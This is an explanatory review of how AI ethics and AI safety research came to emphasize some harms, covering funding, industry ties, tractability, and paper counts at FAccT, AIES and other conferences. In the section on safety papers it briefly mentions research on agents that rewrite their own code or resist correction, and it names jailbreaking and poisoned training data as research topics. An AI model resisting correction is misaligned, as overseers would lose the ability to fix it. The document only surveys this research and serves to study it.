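# How AI Ethics and AI Safety Research Came to Emphasize Some Harms over Others

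## The two research fields and the explanations for what they study

AI ethics and AI safety are the two main fields of research on the harms of artificial intelligence. Researchers in AI ethics study harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable. Researchers in AI safety try to prevent capable AI systems from causing severe harm through misalignment (when a system pursues goals its developers did not intend), misuse or loss of human control. Researchers in both fields study some harms much more than others. There is a large literature on group bias in classifiers (programs that sort people or things into categories) and on misalignment in language models, but much less research on effects on work, the environment and the users of deployed products. Possible reasons include funders' preferences, ties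 to technology companies, how easily some problems yield results, and the habits of academic disciplines. Researchers may also have focused on certain harms because those harms are the worst.

The border between the fields is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) set out a simple definition of AI safety as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, which would make AI ethics a part of it. They argue that this definition fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. The two communities have also had different founders and meetings.

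### Origins

AI ethics grew out of worry about decisions that institutions were already handing to software. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) trace its technical side to data-mining researchers who, from about the mid-2000s, noticed bias in systems that learn from data. Interest rose after the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of racial inequality in US pretrial detention software. By then the field had a regular workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), which *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) dates to December 2014. In February 2018 that workshop and several like it grew into a full conference in New York, called FAT* until 2020 and FAccT since. A press release from ACM FAccT announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and more than 450 attendees. Both prize-winning papers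 dealt with classification or prediction. One was a mathematical analysis of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in classifiers, and the other was a case study of risk scores for calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The field's other main conference is AIES, on AI, ethics and society.

AI safety research began with concerns about systems that did not yet exist. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer about the field's culture, traces the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. In 2003, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, popularised the best-known thought experiment, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them. Both men wrote about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent,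 drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Early names for the subject were "machine ethics" and "Friendly AI"; *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with coining "AI safety" in 2010. Most academics considered the subject fringe. The field turned towards mainstream machine learning around 2016, when Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and another group published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of five technical problems. Much of the field's money has come from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum.

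Each field turned a fear into a problem engineers could work on. Andrus and colleagues identify the fear as extinction in AI safety and inequity in fair machine learning, the technical core of AI ethics. Safety researchers ask whether the goal in a program matches what the relevant humans want. Fairness researchers define criteria that a classifier can meet or miss, such as equal error rates across groups. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), when a system does harm, safety researchers often look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look at the historical inequalities that the system encodes and spreads. Neither field is an obvious place to study harms that fit neither explanation, such as people slowly losing a skill because they rely on a chatbot.

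### How a research agenda forms

A research agenda is the set of problems that people in a field treat as worth working on. It shows in the field's papers, grants and calls for proposals, and it builds up from many separate decisions by people who are mostly thinking about their own next project.

Students often choose which harm to focus on years before they apply for a grant, if they ever do. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imagined computer science undergraduate who worries about the consequences of the technology, joins a student group, reads books like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, and ends up building language models at a company while reading safety papers in the evenings.

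Supervisors and budgets then narrow the options. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers across the two fields and interviewed 17. They asked about methods, particularly why so few researchers collect data from people, so their evidence bears only indirectly on the choice of harms. But the pressures they recorded could also affect the choice of topics. One doctoral student described an adviser who cared only about benchmark scores and artificial general intelligence. The student planned to "shoehorn in" more important things while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee had to drop a study of how people interact with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, after losing a major grant. A third estimated that computational work costs under $1,000 a paper.

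What researchers can publish also affects what they study. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) argues that textbooks, advisers and journals teach researchers what is "in scope", which in technical fields tends to mean what they can model. Company staff also have to consider clearance, and a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that people hesitate to start work they expect the company to block. Once a topic is growing, its growth draws in more people. The researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave this account of why academics took up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what goes on inside a neural network: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

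Sociologists call the research that such a process leaves out "undone science." Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), in *Undone Science*, use the term for research that social movements or civil society groups want but that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored. They drew on four studies from outside computing. In one, interviewers asked 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about knowledge they had decided not to produce. Formal bans explained only some of these decisions. More often, the researchers described unwritten rules they had learned by watching a colleague get into trouble. Alcohol researchers, for example, said that trials of moderate drinking for alcoholics were politically taboo. Frickel and colleagues conclude that such private decisions can change a field's agenda even when funding hardly changes, which is a reason not to treat money as the only explanation.

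In their breast cancer case, a marginal group of patient advocates in Britain wanted more research on environmental causes of the disease, but most advocates and the leading research networks thought the subject was not worth pursuing. Research is "undone" only from the point of view of somebody who wants it, so calling research on an AI harm "undone" doesn't establish whether that harm deserves more study.

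### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are about emphasis, meaning the share of a field's papers, citations or money that goes to a given harm. If funders set the agenda, a new grant programme should lead to more papers on its subject within a few years, and a funder's exit should lead to fewer. Papers on harms that interest no funder should stay rare, even when those harms are easy to study.

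An industry tie is a link between a researcher and a company, such as a grant, a job, a fellowship or a co-authored paper. If ties influence which harms researchers study, we would expect authors with ties to avoid harms that implicate the company's products more than authors without ties who write similar papers. When both groups neglect a harm equally, ties are probably not the cause, unless they are so common that even authors without them work in a field that companies have shaped.

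Companies can also draw attention away from a topic by funding sound research on another. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) analyses cases in which company-funded research is accurate, often of high quality, and still misleading about something important. Northeastern University, where Freeborn works, describes their example of Coca-Cola, which drew attention away from sugary drinks by funding research on exercise and weight. A search for missing topics would not catch this, so one also has to look for topics that company-linked authors cover unusually often. *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine*, a review of reproductive medicine, notes that when research on a technology's risks is scarce, there is often plenty of industry-funded research supporting its safety.

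Tractability is how easily a problem yields publishable results with the data, methods and time available. If tractability explains which harms get studied, a harm with a public dataset and an agreed score should attract researchers in both companies and universities, and a new dataset on a neglected harm should lead to more papers even if funding stays the same. Roytburg and Miller report a related complaint from engineers about AI ethics, that they cannot tell from a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" what to change when training a model.

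Disciplinary norms, a field's shared standards for good questions, methods and evidence, are hard to separate from tractability, because training determines which methods a researcher finds easy. A useful test would compare people from different disciplines who had the same money and data. If norms matter, sociologists and computer scientists should still choose different harms. Dean and colleagues compare AI safety, fair machine learning and a third area concerned with robots and other machines that work around people. Researchers in all three broadly agree that AI systems should be both safe and fair, yet each community has built its work around its own abstractions and its own sense of a well-posed problem. This comparison is interpretive and doesn't test the effect of norms, but it suggests that shared values are not enough to lead researchers to the same topics.

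Finally, researchers may emphasize some harms over others because those harms are larger. If so, emphasis on a harm should rise as the harm grows, regardless of who funds the research. The early history of AI ethics partly supports this explanation, since Bo and colleagues link the field's growth to when deployed systems began to cause visible, documented damage. But the most visible harms are not necessarily the largest, since journalists can demonstrate a harm that leaves court records much sooner than an equally serious one that leaves none. For AI safety, the prediction has to be about expected harm (severity multiplied by probability) because the worst outcomes have not happened, and people disagree enormously about their probability.

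### Why the explanations are hard to test

Anyone who says that a harm gets "too much" attention needs some idea of the right amount. Medicine has tried harder than most fields to supply one. Health researchers measure the burden of a disease in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), which add the years of life lost to early death to the years lived in ill health, weighted by severity. Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011), in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, note that in 1996 this measure explained 39% of the variation in US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spending across diseases. *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* gives 33% for 2006. Other measures match funding less closely. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* describes a comparison of 29 conditions in which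 funding had little or no correlation with the number of new cases, the number of existing cases or the death rate.

So the choice of measure affects the conclusion, even in a field with good death records. A perfect match between funding and disease burden would also not be ideal. The NIH considers scientific opportunity too, and research on a rare disease close to a cure may be a better use of money than research on a common one for which nobody has a promising idea.

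Researchers have no accepted unit for comparing AI harms as different as a wrongly refused loan, a lost job and a small chance of extinction. According to Roytburg and Miller's summary, critics of AI safety say that its focus on improbable catastrophes takes money and talent from work on harms that marginalised people suffer now. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can conclude from the same counts of papers that safety is the neglected field.

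Paper counts can be a misleading measure of emphasis. By the estimates that Bo and colleagues heard, $300,000 would pay for one large study with human participants or more than 300 computational papers. If a funder split its budget evenly between two harms, and researchers studied one through such human studies and the other with benchmarks, the second would get more than 300 times as many papers for the same money.

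A second problem is that the forces overlap. The first FAT* conference took grants from the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook, so its programme cannot be used to separate the effect of philanthropy from that of industry. Transformer describes effective altruists as favouring tractable causes. Its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker associated with effective altruism. When an effective altruist donor pays for work on an easily measured problem, funding and tractability explain the grant equally well. The informative cases are those in which the forces favour different outcomes, such as when a harm is easy to measure but embarrassing to a company.

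The third problem is telling selection from influence. If researchers with a certain funder write about certain harms, the funder may have changed their topics (influence), or it may have picked people who already worked on them (selection). *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) shows that selection alone can change which methods a field uses. Its example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which many doctors prescribed to prevent heart attacks. The cardiologist Joel Morganroth judged the drugs by whether they suppressed the irregular beats, which takes days or weeks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard judged them by whether patients died, which takes years and costs far more. Drug companies funded Morganroth, whose views were the same before and after. They cancelled their contracts with another early enthusiast, Robert Winkle, after he found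 a potentially deadly side effect and began more rigorous tests. The quick method became standard, until a randomised trial showed in 1989 that the drugs raised the death rate.

Holman and Bruner then built a simulation to check that this could happen without corruption. Twenty simulated researchers compare a drug, which works 45% of the time, with no treatment, which works 50% of the time. Their methods differ, so some overestimate the drug's success rate. A company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method inflates that rate by more than three percentage points. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies the method of someone already there, most probably someone who runs many trials. The simulated researchers update their beliefs by the rules of probability and ignore who funds the trials. The company's money still made the group less likely to settle on the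 right answer, and larger sums did more damage. The money had no such effect only when everyone began with the same method. An independent funder could worsen the problem by rewarding the most productive researchers, because the company's money had already made the researchers it funded more productive.

A difference between funded and unfunded AI researchers at a single point in time is therefore weak evidence about cause. Records of the same people before and after a grant can reveal its influence on their work, but they cannot rule out selection. Even if no one changes topic, the funded researchers may publish more, train more students and gradually make up more of the field. Detecting this kind of selection requires data on the whole field over time, including who stays, who gets students and what newcomers work on.

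## What AI ethics papers and guidelines cover

Publications are the easiest way to follow a whole field over time, and several research groups have counted the topics of AI ethics papers. In the counts that sort papers by content, the largest topic is unequal treatment of different groups of people. Few papers cover regulation, work or the environment. Most of these counts cover the FAccT and AIES conferences, while keyword studies also cover journals.

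### Keyword studies of journals

The broadest counts come from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications through their keywords, authors, affiliations and citations. Tararina, Gorshkova and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and social dynamics in artificial intelligence and society*, examined publications from 2020 to 2025 in two large databases, Web of Science and Scopus. They found that the number of publications more than doubled in both, with particularly strong growth between 2023 and 2024. The central keywords were "AI", "ethics" and "machine learning", while "ChatGPT" and "generative AI" were becoming more common. Scopus had better coverage of health sciences and new technology, and Web of Science of ethics.

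Gao, Haverly and colleagues (2024), in *AI Ethics*, reviewed two decades of papers and divided them into three phases. After an incubation period, researchers concentrated on giving AI human-like attributes, and later on making AI "human-centric". The review also identifies seven key issues: transparency, privacy, justice and fairness, the status of AI systems, "algocracy" (rule by algorithms) together with human enfeeblement, superintelligence, and the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is hard to change by the time its effects are clear. Some of the AI ethics literature therefore deals with the same distant prospects as AI safety, though the list gives little indication of how much is written about each issue.

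*Ethics and privacy of artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) pairs 15 AI techniques with 17 ethical issues. Such pairs could show whether an issue comes up mainly with one technology.

Studies of this kind often use keyword co-occurrence. Software counts how often each pair of keywords chosen by authors appears on the same paper. A paper with the keywords "AI", "privacy" and "health" adds one to the count for each of three pairs. After processing thousands of papers, the software draws every keyword as a dot, links the pairs that often occur together, and groups closely linked dots into clusters, which the researchers then name.

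A keyword map is a better guide to a field's vocabulary than to its priorities. In a map of papers found by searching for "AI" and "ethics", those two words will be at the centre because they were the search terms. A rise in the keyword "ChatGPT" doesn't show whether people are writing about cheating, privacy or lost jobs. Keywords are also ambiguous. "Bias" can mean a statistical property or a social wrong, and "alignment" can refer to human values or to lining up two images. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), which maps keywords and citations in a neighbouring field, warns that bibliometrics gives no insight into the content of articles, and supplements its maps with a close analysis of the most cited works.

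*The Key Concepts of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) found 37 recurring keywords in 83 papers and sorted them into nine categories, but could not identify the field's main studies from keywords alone. *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (2018) searched paper titles at leading AI and robotics conferences and found that words related to ethics were much rarer than the names of classical or fashionable techniques. However, a title search misses papers that discuss harm under a technical title.

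### Four years of FAccT

In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) labelled 224 papers from the FAccT conference's first four years, 2018 to 2021, by topic, method, field of application and dataset. Of these papers, 186 were full-length. The researchers began with three topics from the conference's name and added a fourth, long-term impact, after a trial on a fifth of the papers. A paper could have several topics.

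Fairness came up in 69% of papers, transparency in 26%, accountability in 26% and long-term impact in 17%, while 31% dealt with other topics, such as privacy and human factors. Most fairness papers were about differences in outcomes between social groups, such as a classifier wrongly rejecting more applicants from one group than from another. Few examined whether the procedure behind a decision was fair. Papers on accountability mostly proposed technical auditing tools or industry standards, which are ways for companies to govern themselves. Laufer and colleagues found very little on regulation or how to enforce it.

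The labels depended on human judgement, and the team disclosed what might have influenced theirs. Three of the five had long been involved in FAccT research, and they started the project believing that the conference needed a wider range of issues and politics. They therefore checked the result with two automatic methods. The first, a topic model, finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same papers. It produced 22 topics, four of which were about fairness, and fairness and machine learning dominated in every year. The second looked for clusters in the network of citations around FAccT papers. One of the largest clusters combined fairness with machine learning, and others covered bias in computer vision and in word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words). Both methods also found substantial work in law, ethics and social science. The topic model showed that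 this work had grown over the four years, so the conference was broadening by 2021.

Laufer and colleagues also searched the papers for terms from a psychological dictionary that sorts words by moral concern, and the results show how counting words can mislead. "Loyalty" and "authority" seemed surprisingly common for a conference whose members lean left. This was because the dictionary files "group" and "community" under loyalty and "protect" under authority, and FAccT authors probably use these words when they discuss fairness.

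The papers often reused the same few datasets. Of the 75 that used an existing dataset, 14 used Adult Income (US census records, for predicting who earns more than $50,000), 13 used COMPAS (ProPublica's records of defendants and their risk scores) and 8 used German Credit (a thousand people classified as good or bad credit risks). All three are free to download. Only 23 of the 224 papers used original empirical data.

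Laufer and colleagues also emailed a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied. Respondents rated five topics. They gave the development of algorithms a high score for intellectual merit, but rated it below three of the other topics for broader impact and future priority. They also wanted FAccT to take up more values, including sustainability, privacy and intellectual property. These answers count slightly against the idea that researchers study whatever they believe matters most. However, only 6.5% of those contacted replied, and they may have been unusually dissatisfied or unusually loyal.

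Many of the written complaints concerned industry. One respondent wanted the conference to take more care in giving key positions to researchers from large technology companies. Another worried that companies could adopt parts of the research in ways that barely helped the people affected and gave the systems a false legitimacy. A third wrote, "Some questions are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research." Some suggested remedies such as stricter disclosure of funding and fewer corporate researchers on the organising committee, though others hoped FAccT would find a way for industry to contribute. The comments show that some members suspected companies of influencing the agenda, but no quoted respondent named a study that a company had prevented. The comments are therefore more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence.

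### Which people the papers are about

A paper can prove that two definitions of fairness conflict without discussing anybody in particular or mentioning a loan or a prison. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) set out to measure how often papers leave out such specifics. They analysed 526 FAccT and AIES papers from 2018 to 2021, reading the abstract, introduction and conclusion or discussion of each. Two people independently labelled 91% of the papers and almost always agreed.

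The survey classed a paper as "concrete" if it dealt with an existing application, a specific group of people or a particular social setting, and "abstract" if it approached ethics mainly through mathematics, thought experiments or universal principles. It classed 52% of the papers as concrete. The survey also rated how seriously each paper took the possibility that a system harms some people more than others. Forty percent of the papers did not mention any impact on individuals or groups, and another 31% mentioned unequal impact without really engaging with it. Of the papers that treated unequal harm as their main subject, 89% named the people affected, compared with 37% of those that mentioned it in passing. Race and gender were by far the most common categories.

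The share of papers with no mention of impact fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021, while the share with substantial or central attention to unequal harm rose from 12% to 37%. Part of this change may come from the mix of conferences, because AIES supplied most of the 2018 papers and its papers were more abstract than FAccT's. But the share of AIES papers with no mention of impact also fell, from 70% to 34%, so FAccT's growth does not fully explain the shift towards people's experience of AI.

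ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS was among the works cited most often in the papers that Birhane and colleagues reviewed. Many of the papers citing it used its dataset to test methods for predicting reoffending more fairly, without discussing how the records came about or why police and courts treat some communities as more criminal in the first place. Birhane and colleagues found this kind of discussion lacking even in papers with real data. A researcher who takes the prediction task as given will not ask what would help a released prisoner find a place in society. A count of papers by topic would list such work under criminal justice without showing that its question is about error rates.

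Some of the ratings are contestable. Birhane and colleagues argue openly for research that starts from the position of marginalised people, and their scheme includes a category called "inadequate". They put a paper on predicting rearrest in that category, although it was meant to help the Los Angeles City Attorney's office prepare social services. The paper discussed equity, but they thought it said too little about the institutions involved. Close agreement between two readers shows that they applied the scheme consistently, but the scheme could still be too harsh on theory. An abstract result about conflicting definitions of fairness can still help somebody audit a real system.

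In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) examined whom the field studies by looking at where its data come from. They borrowed the test from psychology, where critics have long complained that studies rely on people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") countries. They went through 416 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022 and kept the 128 that had human data from an identifiable country. In 84% of these, all the data came from Western countries, home to less than 12% of the world's population, and in 63% all of it came from the United States. Only 7% used exclusively non-Western data.

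FAccT did worse on this measure than CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, where the figure was 76%. Three of the same researchers later studied ICWSM, a conference on the web and social media. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026) reports that the figure there was only 37%, so computing research does not have to rely heavily on Western data.

The reuse of old datasets is an obvious possible explanation for the Western skew. Of the 128 papers, 90 relied entirely on existing data, and Adult Income, COMPAS and German Credit were again the three most used datasets. Septiandri and colleagues conclude that only researchers who ran their own interviews or surveys added diversity, but in their statistical test, papers with newly collected data were only slightly less Western, and the difference could have been due to chance. The number of countries represented among a paper's authors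 did not explain the gap with CHI either. The study also had to leave out datasets of unknown origin, including some large collections of faces that may well include people from many countries. Its figure of 93.6% for the share of participants who were American depends on an unusual way of counting, in which a dataset of 1,000 people that appears in 13 papers counts as 13,000 participants.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

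Silva and Oduro (2026) provide the most detailed recent count in *Whose Safety?*, which covers ten conferences in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics from 2020 to 2025. They used language models to sort 69,290 papers by title and abstract, identified 4,226 whose main focus was AI ethics, and assigned each of those a single main topic.

| Group of topics | Papers | Share | Topics within the group |
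|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | 1,778 | 42.1% | Unfair allocation (883), social bias and stereotypes (690), systems that work worse for some groups (205) |
| Privacy and surveillance | 976 | 23.1% | Privacy (949), surveillance and policing (27) |
| Information, society and values | 723 | 17.1% | Philosophical foundations (313), copyright, consent and provenance (190), misinformation (187), environmental and societal impact (33) |
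| Accountability and transparency | 194 | 4.6% | Documentation (93), ways to contest a decision (70), explanations for affected people (31) |
| Participation and power | 194 | 4.6% | Community participation in design (94), labour and data work (58), the Global South (42) |
| Governance and law | 183 | 4.3% | Regulation and standards (140), AI in the public sector (25), anti-discrimination law (18) |
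| Auditing | 178 | 4.2% | Audit methods and access (111), audits of particular systems for bias (67) |

Fairness is still the largest topic. Its share was 69% in Laufer and colleagues' study and 42% in Silva and Oduro's, but the difference isn't evidence of a decline, because the first study allowed several topics per paper and looked only at FAccT, while the second allowed one and included the large technical conferences. Those conferences published about two-thirds of the ethics papers, so looking only at FAccT and AIES leaves out most of the field. The two ethics conferences' share of ethics papers fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25, even though both roughly tripled in size between 2020 and 2025. Over the whole period, ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of all accepted papers, and by 2025 safety papers outnumbered them.

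Some of the sharpest contrasts are within the groups. There are 35 times as many papers on privacy as on surveillance and policing, although the topics are closely related. Labour and data work account for 1.4% of ethics papers, and environmental and societal impact for 0.8%. Ethics papers also use automated metrics (68.5%) far more often than evidence from deployed systems (4.8%).

These shares depend on how well a language model classifies abstracts. Silva and Oduro ran a second model on a sample. One of the researchers then judged the cases where the models disagreed and sided with the original label in 73% of them. Their checks focused on whether a paper belonged in the study and how it treated race, their main interest, so the finer topic labels are less certain. A few misclassified papers could noticeably change a count of 33, but not a count of 1,778.

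Nobody has formally barred the topics that are rarely covered. ACM FAccT expressly welcomes work on the "material, environmental, and economic effects of computational systems" in the statement of scope that opens its 2025 *List of accepted papers*. Such statements may change little, since authors choose their own topics and reviewers decide which papers to accept.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 FAccT and AIES papers, from the founding of both conferences to July 2025, with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Work conditions, the environment and management by algorithm came up much more in the ethics papers. This is compatible with the low figures for labour and the environment, because a topic can be much more common in ethics papers than in safety papers and still be rare. For example, energy use would stand out in the comparison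 if 1% of ethics papers and almost no safety papers discussed it. The same study found that ethics conferences have begun to publish on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and on poisoned training data, which used to be subjects for safety and security researchers.

Reviews of particular concepts suggest that the technical slant Laufer and colleagues saw in 2021 has lasted. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, found 241 FAccT and AIES papers from 2018 to 2025 that used the word "trustworthiness", and closely analysed the 43 that engaged with it substantially. Technical attributes such as robustness and transparency got much more attention than a system's social and institutional setting. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of 189 papers from technical and ethics venues, concludes that research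 on AI bias has a narrow idea of bias centred on gender. In Silva and Oduro's data, papers focused on race stayed at 5–7% of ethics research every year from 2020 to 2025. The abstracts of 137 of the 254 papers focused on race mentioned only racial or ethnic minorities in general.

### Guidelines

Companies, governments and non-profit groups have also published guidelines for AI, particularly from 2016 to 2019. These documents are less direct evidence about research than papers are, since adding a principle to a list takes little effort. They show which concerns organisations thought they had to mention.

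In *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 such documents and sorted their contents into 11 principles. No principle appeared in all of them. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents. Justice and fairness appeared in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Only 14 documents mentioned sustainability, and 6 mentioned solidarity, which included most discussion of AI's effect on the labour market. The order is similar in the research papers, with fairness and transparency near the top and work and the environment near the bottom.

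*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 guidelines and found that accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in about 80% of them. Hagendorff suggested that these values are common because engineers can most easily turn them into mathematics and then into technical fixes. This is a version of the tractability argument. It fits privacy and fairness well but is less convincing for accountability, which is hard to put into a formula. Hagendorff also noted that guidelines seldom discussed the hidden social and ecological burdens of AI, such as the labour of people who label data and the energy that systems consume.

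Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, checked 112 documents from 25 countries for 25 ethical topics. Documents from governments and non-governmental organisations covered more topics than those from companies and engaged more with law and regulation. Companies may be steering away from rules that would bind them, but their documents might be narrower even with the best intentions, because a company writing principles for its own products has a narrower job than a government planning for a whole country.

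In *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Owe and Baum (2021) examined academic research, statements of principles and a selection of AI projects, and found limited and inconsistent attention to nonhumans. The main exception was research on the moral status of AI systems themselves. Philosophers had thus written more about whether a machine could be wronged than about how AI affects animals.

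### Why the counts fit several explanations

The emphasis on group fairness is well established, at least as a share of papers. It appears in human labels, topic models, citation clusters and a language model's classification, and the guidelines share it. But it doesn't help us choose between explanations, because they all predict it. Researchers who chose tractable problems would study group fairness, since differences in outcomes between groups are easy to measure with a free dataset. Disciplinary norms would produce the same result, since about 61% of the early FAccT papers came from science and engineering, where people expect a well-posed problem to have a measurable answer. A company might prefer research that improves its classifiers to research on how to regulate them. Biased decisions about bail or medical care are also serious harms, so a field that chose its topics by the size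 of the harm would study them too.

Intellectual property and sustainability are both rare topics, and respondents to the FAccT survey named them among the values the conference should take up. Silva and Oduro counted 190 papers on copyright, consent and provenance, and 33 on environmental and societal impact. Company influence that simply suppressed embarrassing subjects wouldn't explain this difference, because copyright research directly implicates AI companies, which are defendants in many lawsuits about training data. But researchers without industry ties might have written most of the work on copyright, so a fuller explanation would require knowing who wrote the papers and who funded them.

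The counts also include only accepted papers. If labour is rare at FAccT, the reason could be that few people submit papers about it or that reviewers reject them. Economists who study AI and employment usually publish in economics journals, which none of the conference counts include. A low share therefore shows that AI ethics has left a subject largely to other fields, which may or may not have studied it.

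## What AI safety papers cover, and how the balance shifted

AI safety papers are harder to count than AI ethics papers. As Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out in their comparison of the two fields, AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so anyone counting its papers must first decide what to look for. Depending on that choice, the literature up to 2023 contains a few hundred papers or about 45,000, and the largest topic may be noisy data, the inner workings of neural networks or false information.

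### Peer-reviewed research up to 2023

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, took a broad view of the field. They searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The papers also had to contain a word linked to a stage in a system's life, from design to removal. To catch influential work outside the databases, they followed citations from 11 well-known papers. By 1 November 2023 they had 2,666 candidates from the databases and 117 from the citations. They kept 383 after discarding papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow domain.

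They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that makes mistakes because some of its training labels are wrong. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing how a neural network reaches its output, and the third with misspecification, where developers misjudge what a system needs to do. The fourth, "lack of control enforcement", included the mismatch between an agent's goals and human preferences, a central worry in AI safety since its early days. Fewer papers covered learning agents that try dangerous actions, inputs designed to fool a model, or data that change over time. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", included mathematical work on agents that rewrite their own code or resist correction, along with the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

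Most of the research was practical. The most common kind of paper developed and tested an algorithm, and the second most common simulated learning agents. About 10% of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments. Real-world tests of robots and other physical systems were fairly rare. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, a summary for policymakers, Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote that roughly two-thirds of the papers propose or test a way to reduce a risk, and that a very small share are explicitly about extinction. The two researchers conclude that AI safety continues the work of safety engineers in fields like aviation. They worry that equating the field with existential risk drives away people who care about safety for other reasons.

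The search terms contributed to this result. "Robust" is a common word in statistics and machine learning, so searching for it returns many papers about noisy data. Requiring papers to give safety as a motive removed some of them, but the final set still includes much work on standard classifiers by people who may not think of themselves as AI safety researchers.

The choice of databases had a similar effect. Researchers who worry about existential risk often publish preprints or write on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out the forums and included only preprints they found through citations, and list both omissions as limitations. Their review therefore shows that ordinary system failures dominate the peer-reviewed literature, but not how much of the work by people who identify with AI safety is about existential risk. A count of forum posts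 would probably err the other way and overstate that share. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual authors when they later compared AI safety with AI ethics.

### The growth of safety research, 2020–2025

The review also stopped just before the number of safety papers rose sharply. Silva and Oduro, whose counts of ethics topics appear in the previous section, also tracked safety papers at the same ten conferences. They classed 2,182 as mainly about safety, about half as many as they found on ethics.

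Silva and Oduro defined AI safety narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems to prevent misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this definition because it determines which risks companies act on. Leading developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to extra safeguards once a model crosses certain thresholds, which mostly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most of the frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover it. Silva and Oduro also put reliability and explainability in a separate class to keep general improvements in reliability out of the safety count.

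By this definition, there were 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers. The number reached 160 (1.5%) in 2023, 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same six years, nearly quadrupling while the conferences roughly tripled in size. Safety papers started from a much smaller number but grew fast enough to overtake them. Safety's lead in 2025 was larger at the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, which accepted 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers.

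It is safer to say that safety caught up with ethics than that it overtook it, because its lead across all ten conferences was only 69 papers and depends on how one classifies interpretability research. Silva and Oduro counted this research as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even in toy models. Interpretability and related work made up about a third of safety papers in 2025. Without it, there would be about 865 safety papers, well below the figure for ethics. But more than a fifth of ethics papers are about privacy, and excluding them would put safety well ahead.

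Classifier errors could also affect such a small margin. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of the second language model, from a different developer, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.85 for the choice between ethics, safety, reliability and general machine learning, but only 0.46 for whether ethics or safety was a main goal of the paper or a side note. Kappa tends to be low when most items get the same label, as they did here, and the two models still agreed on 85% of papers.

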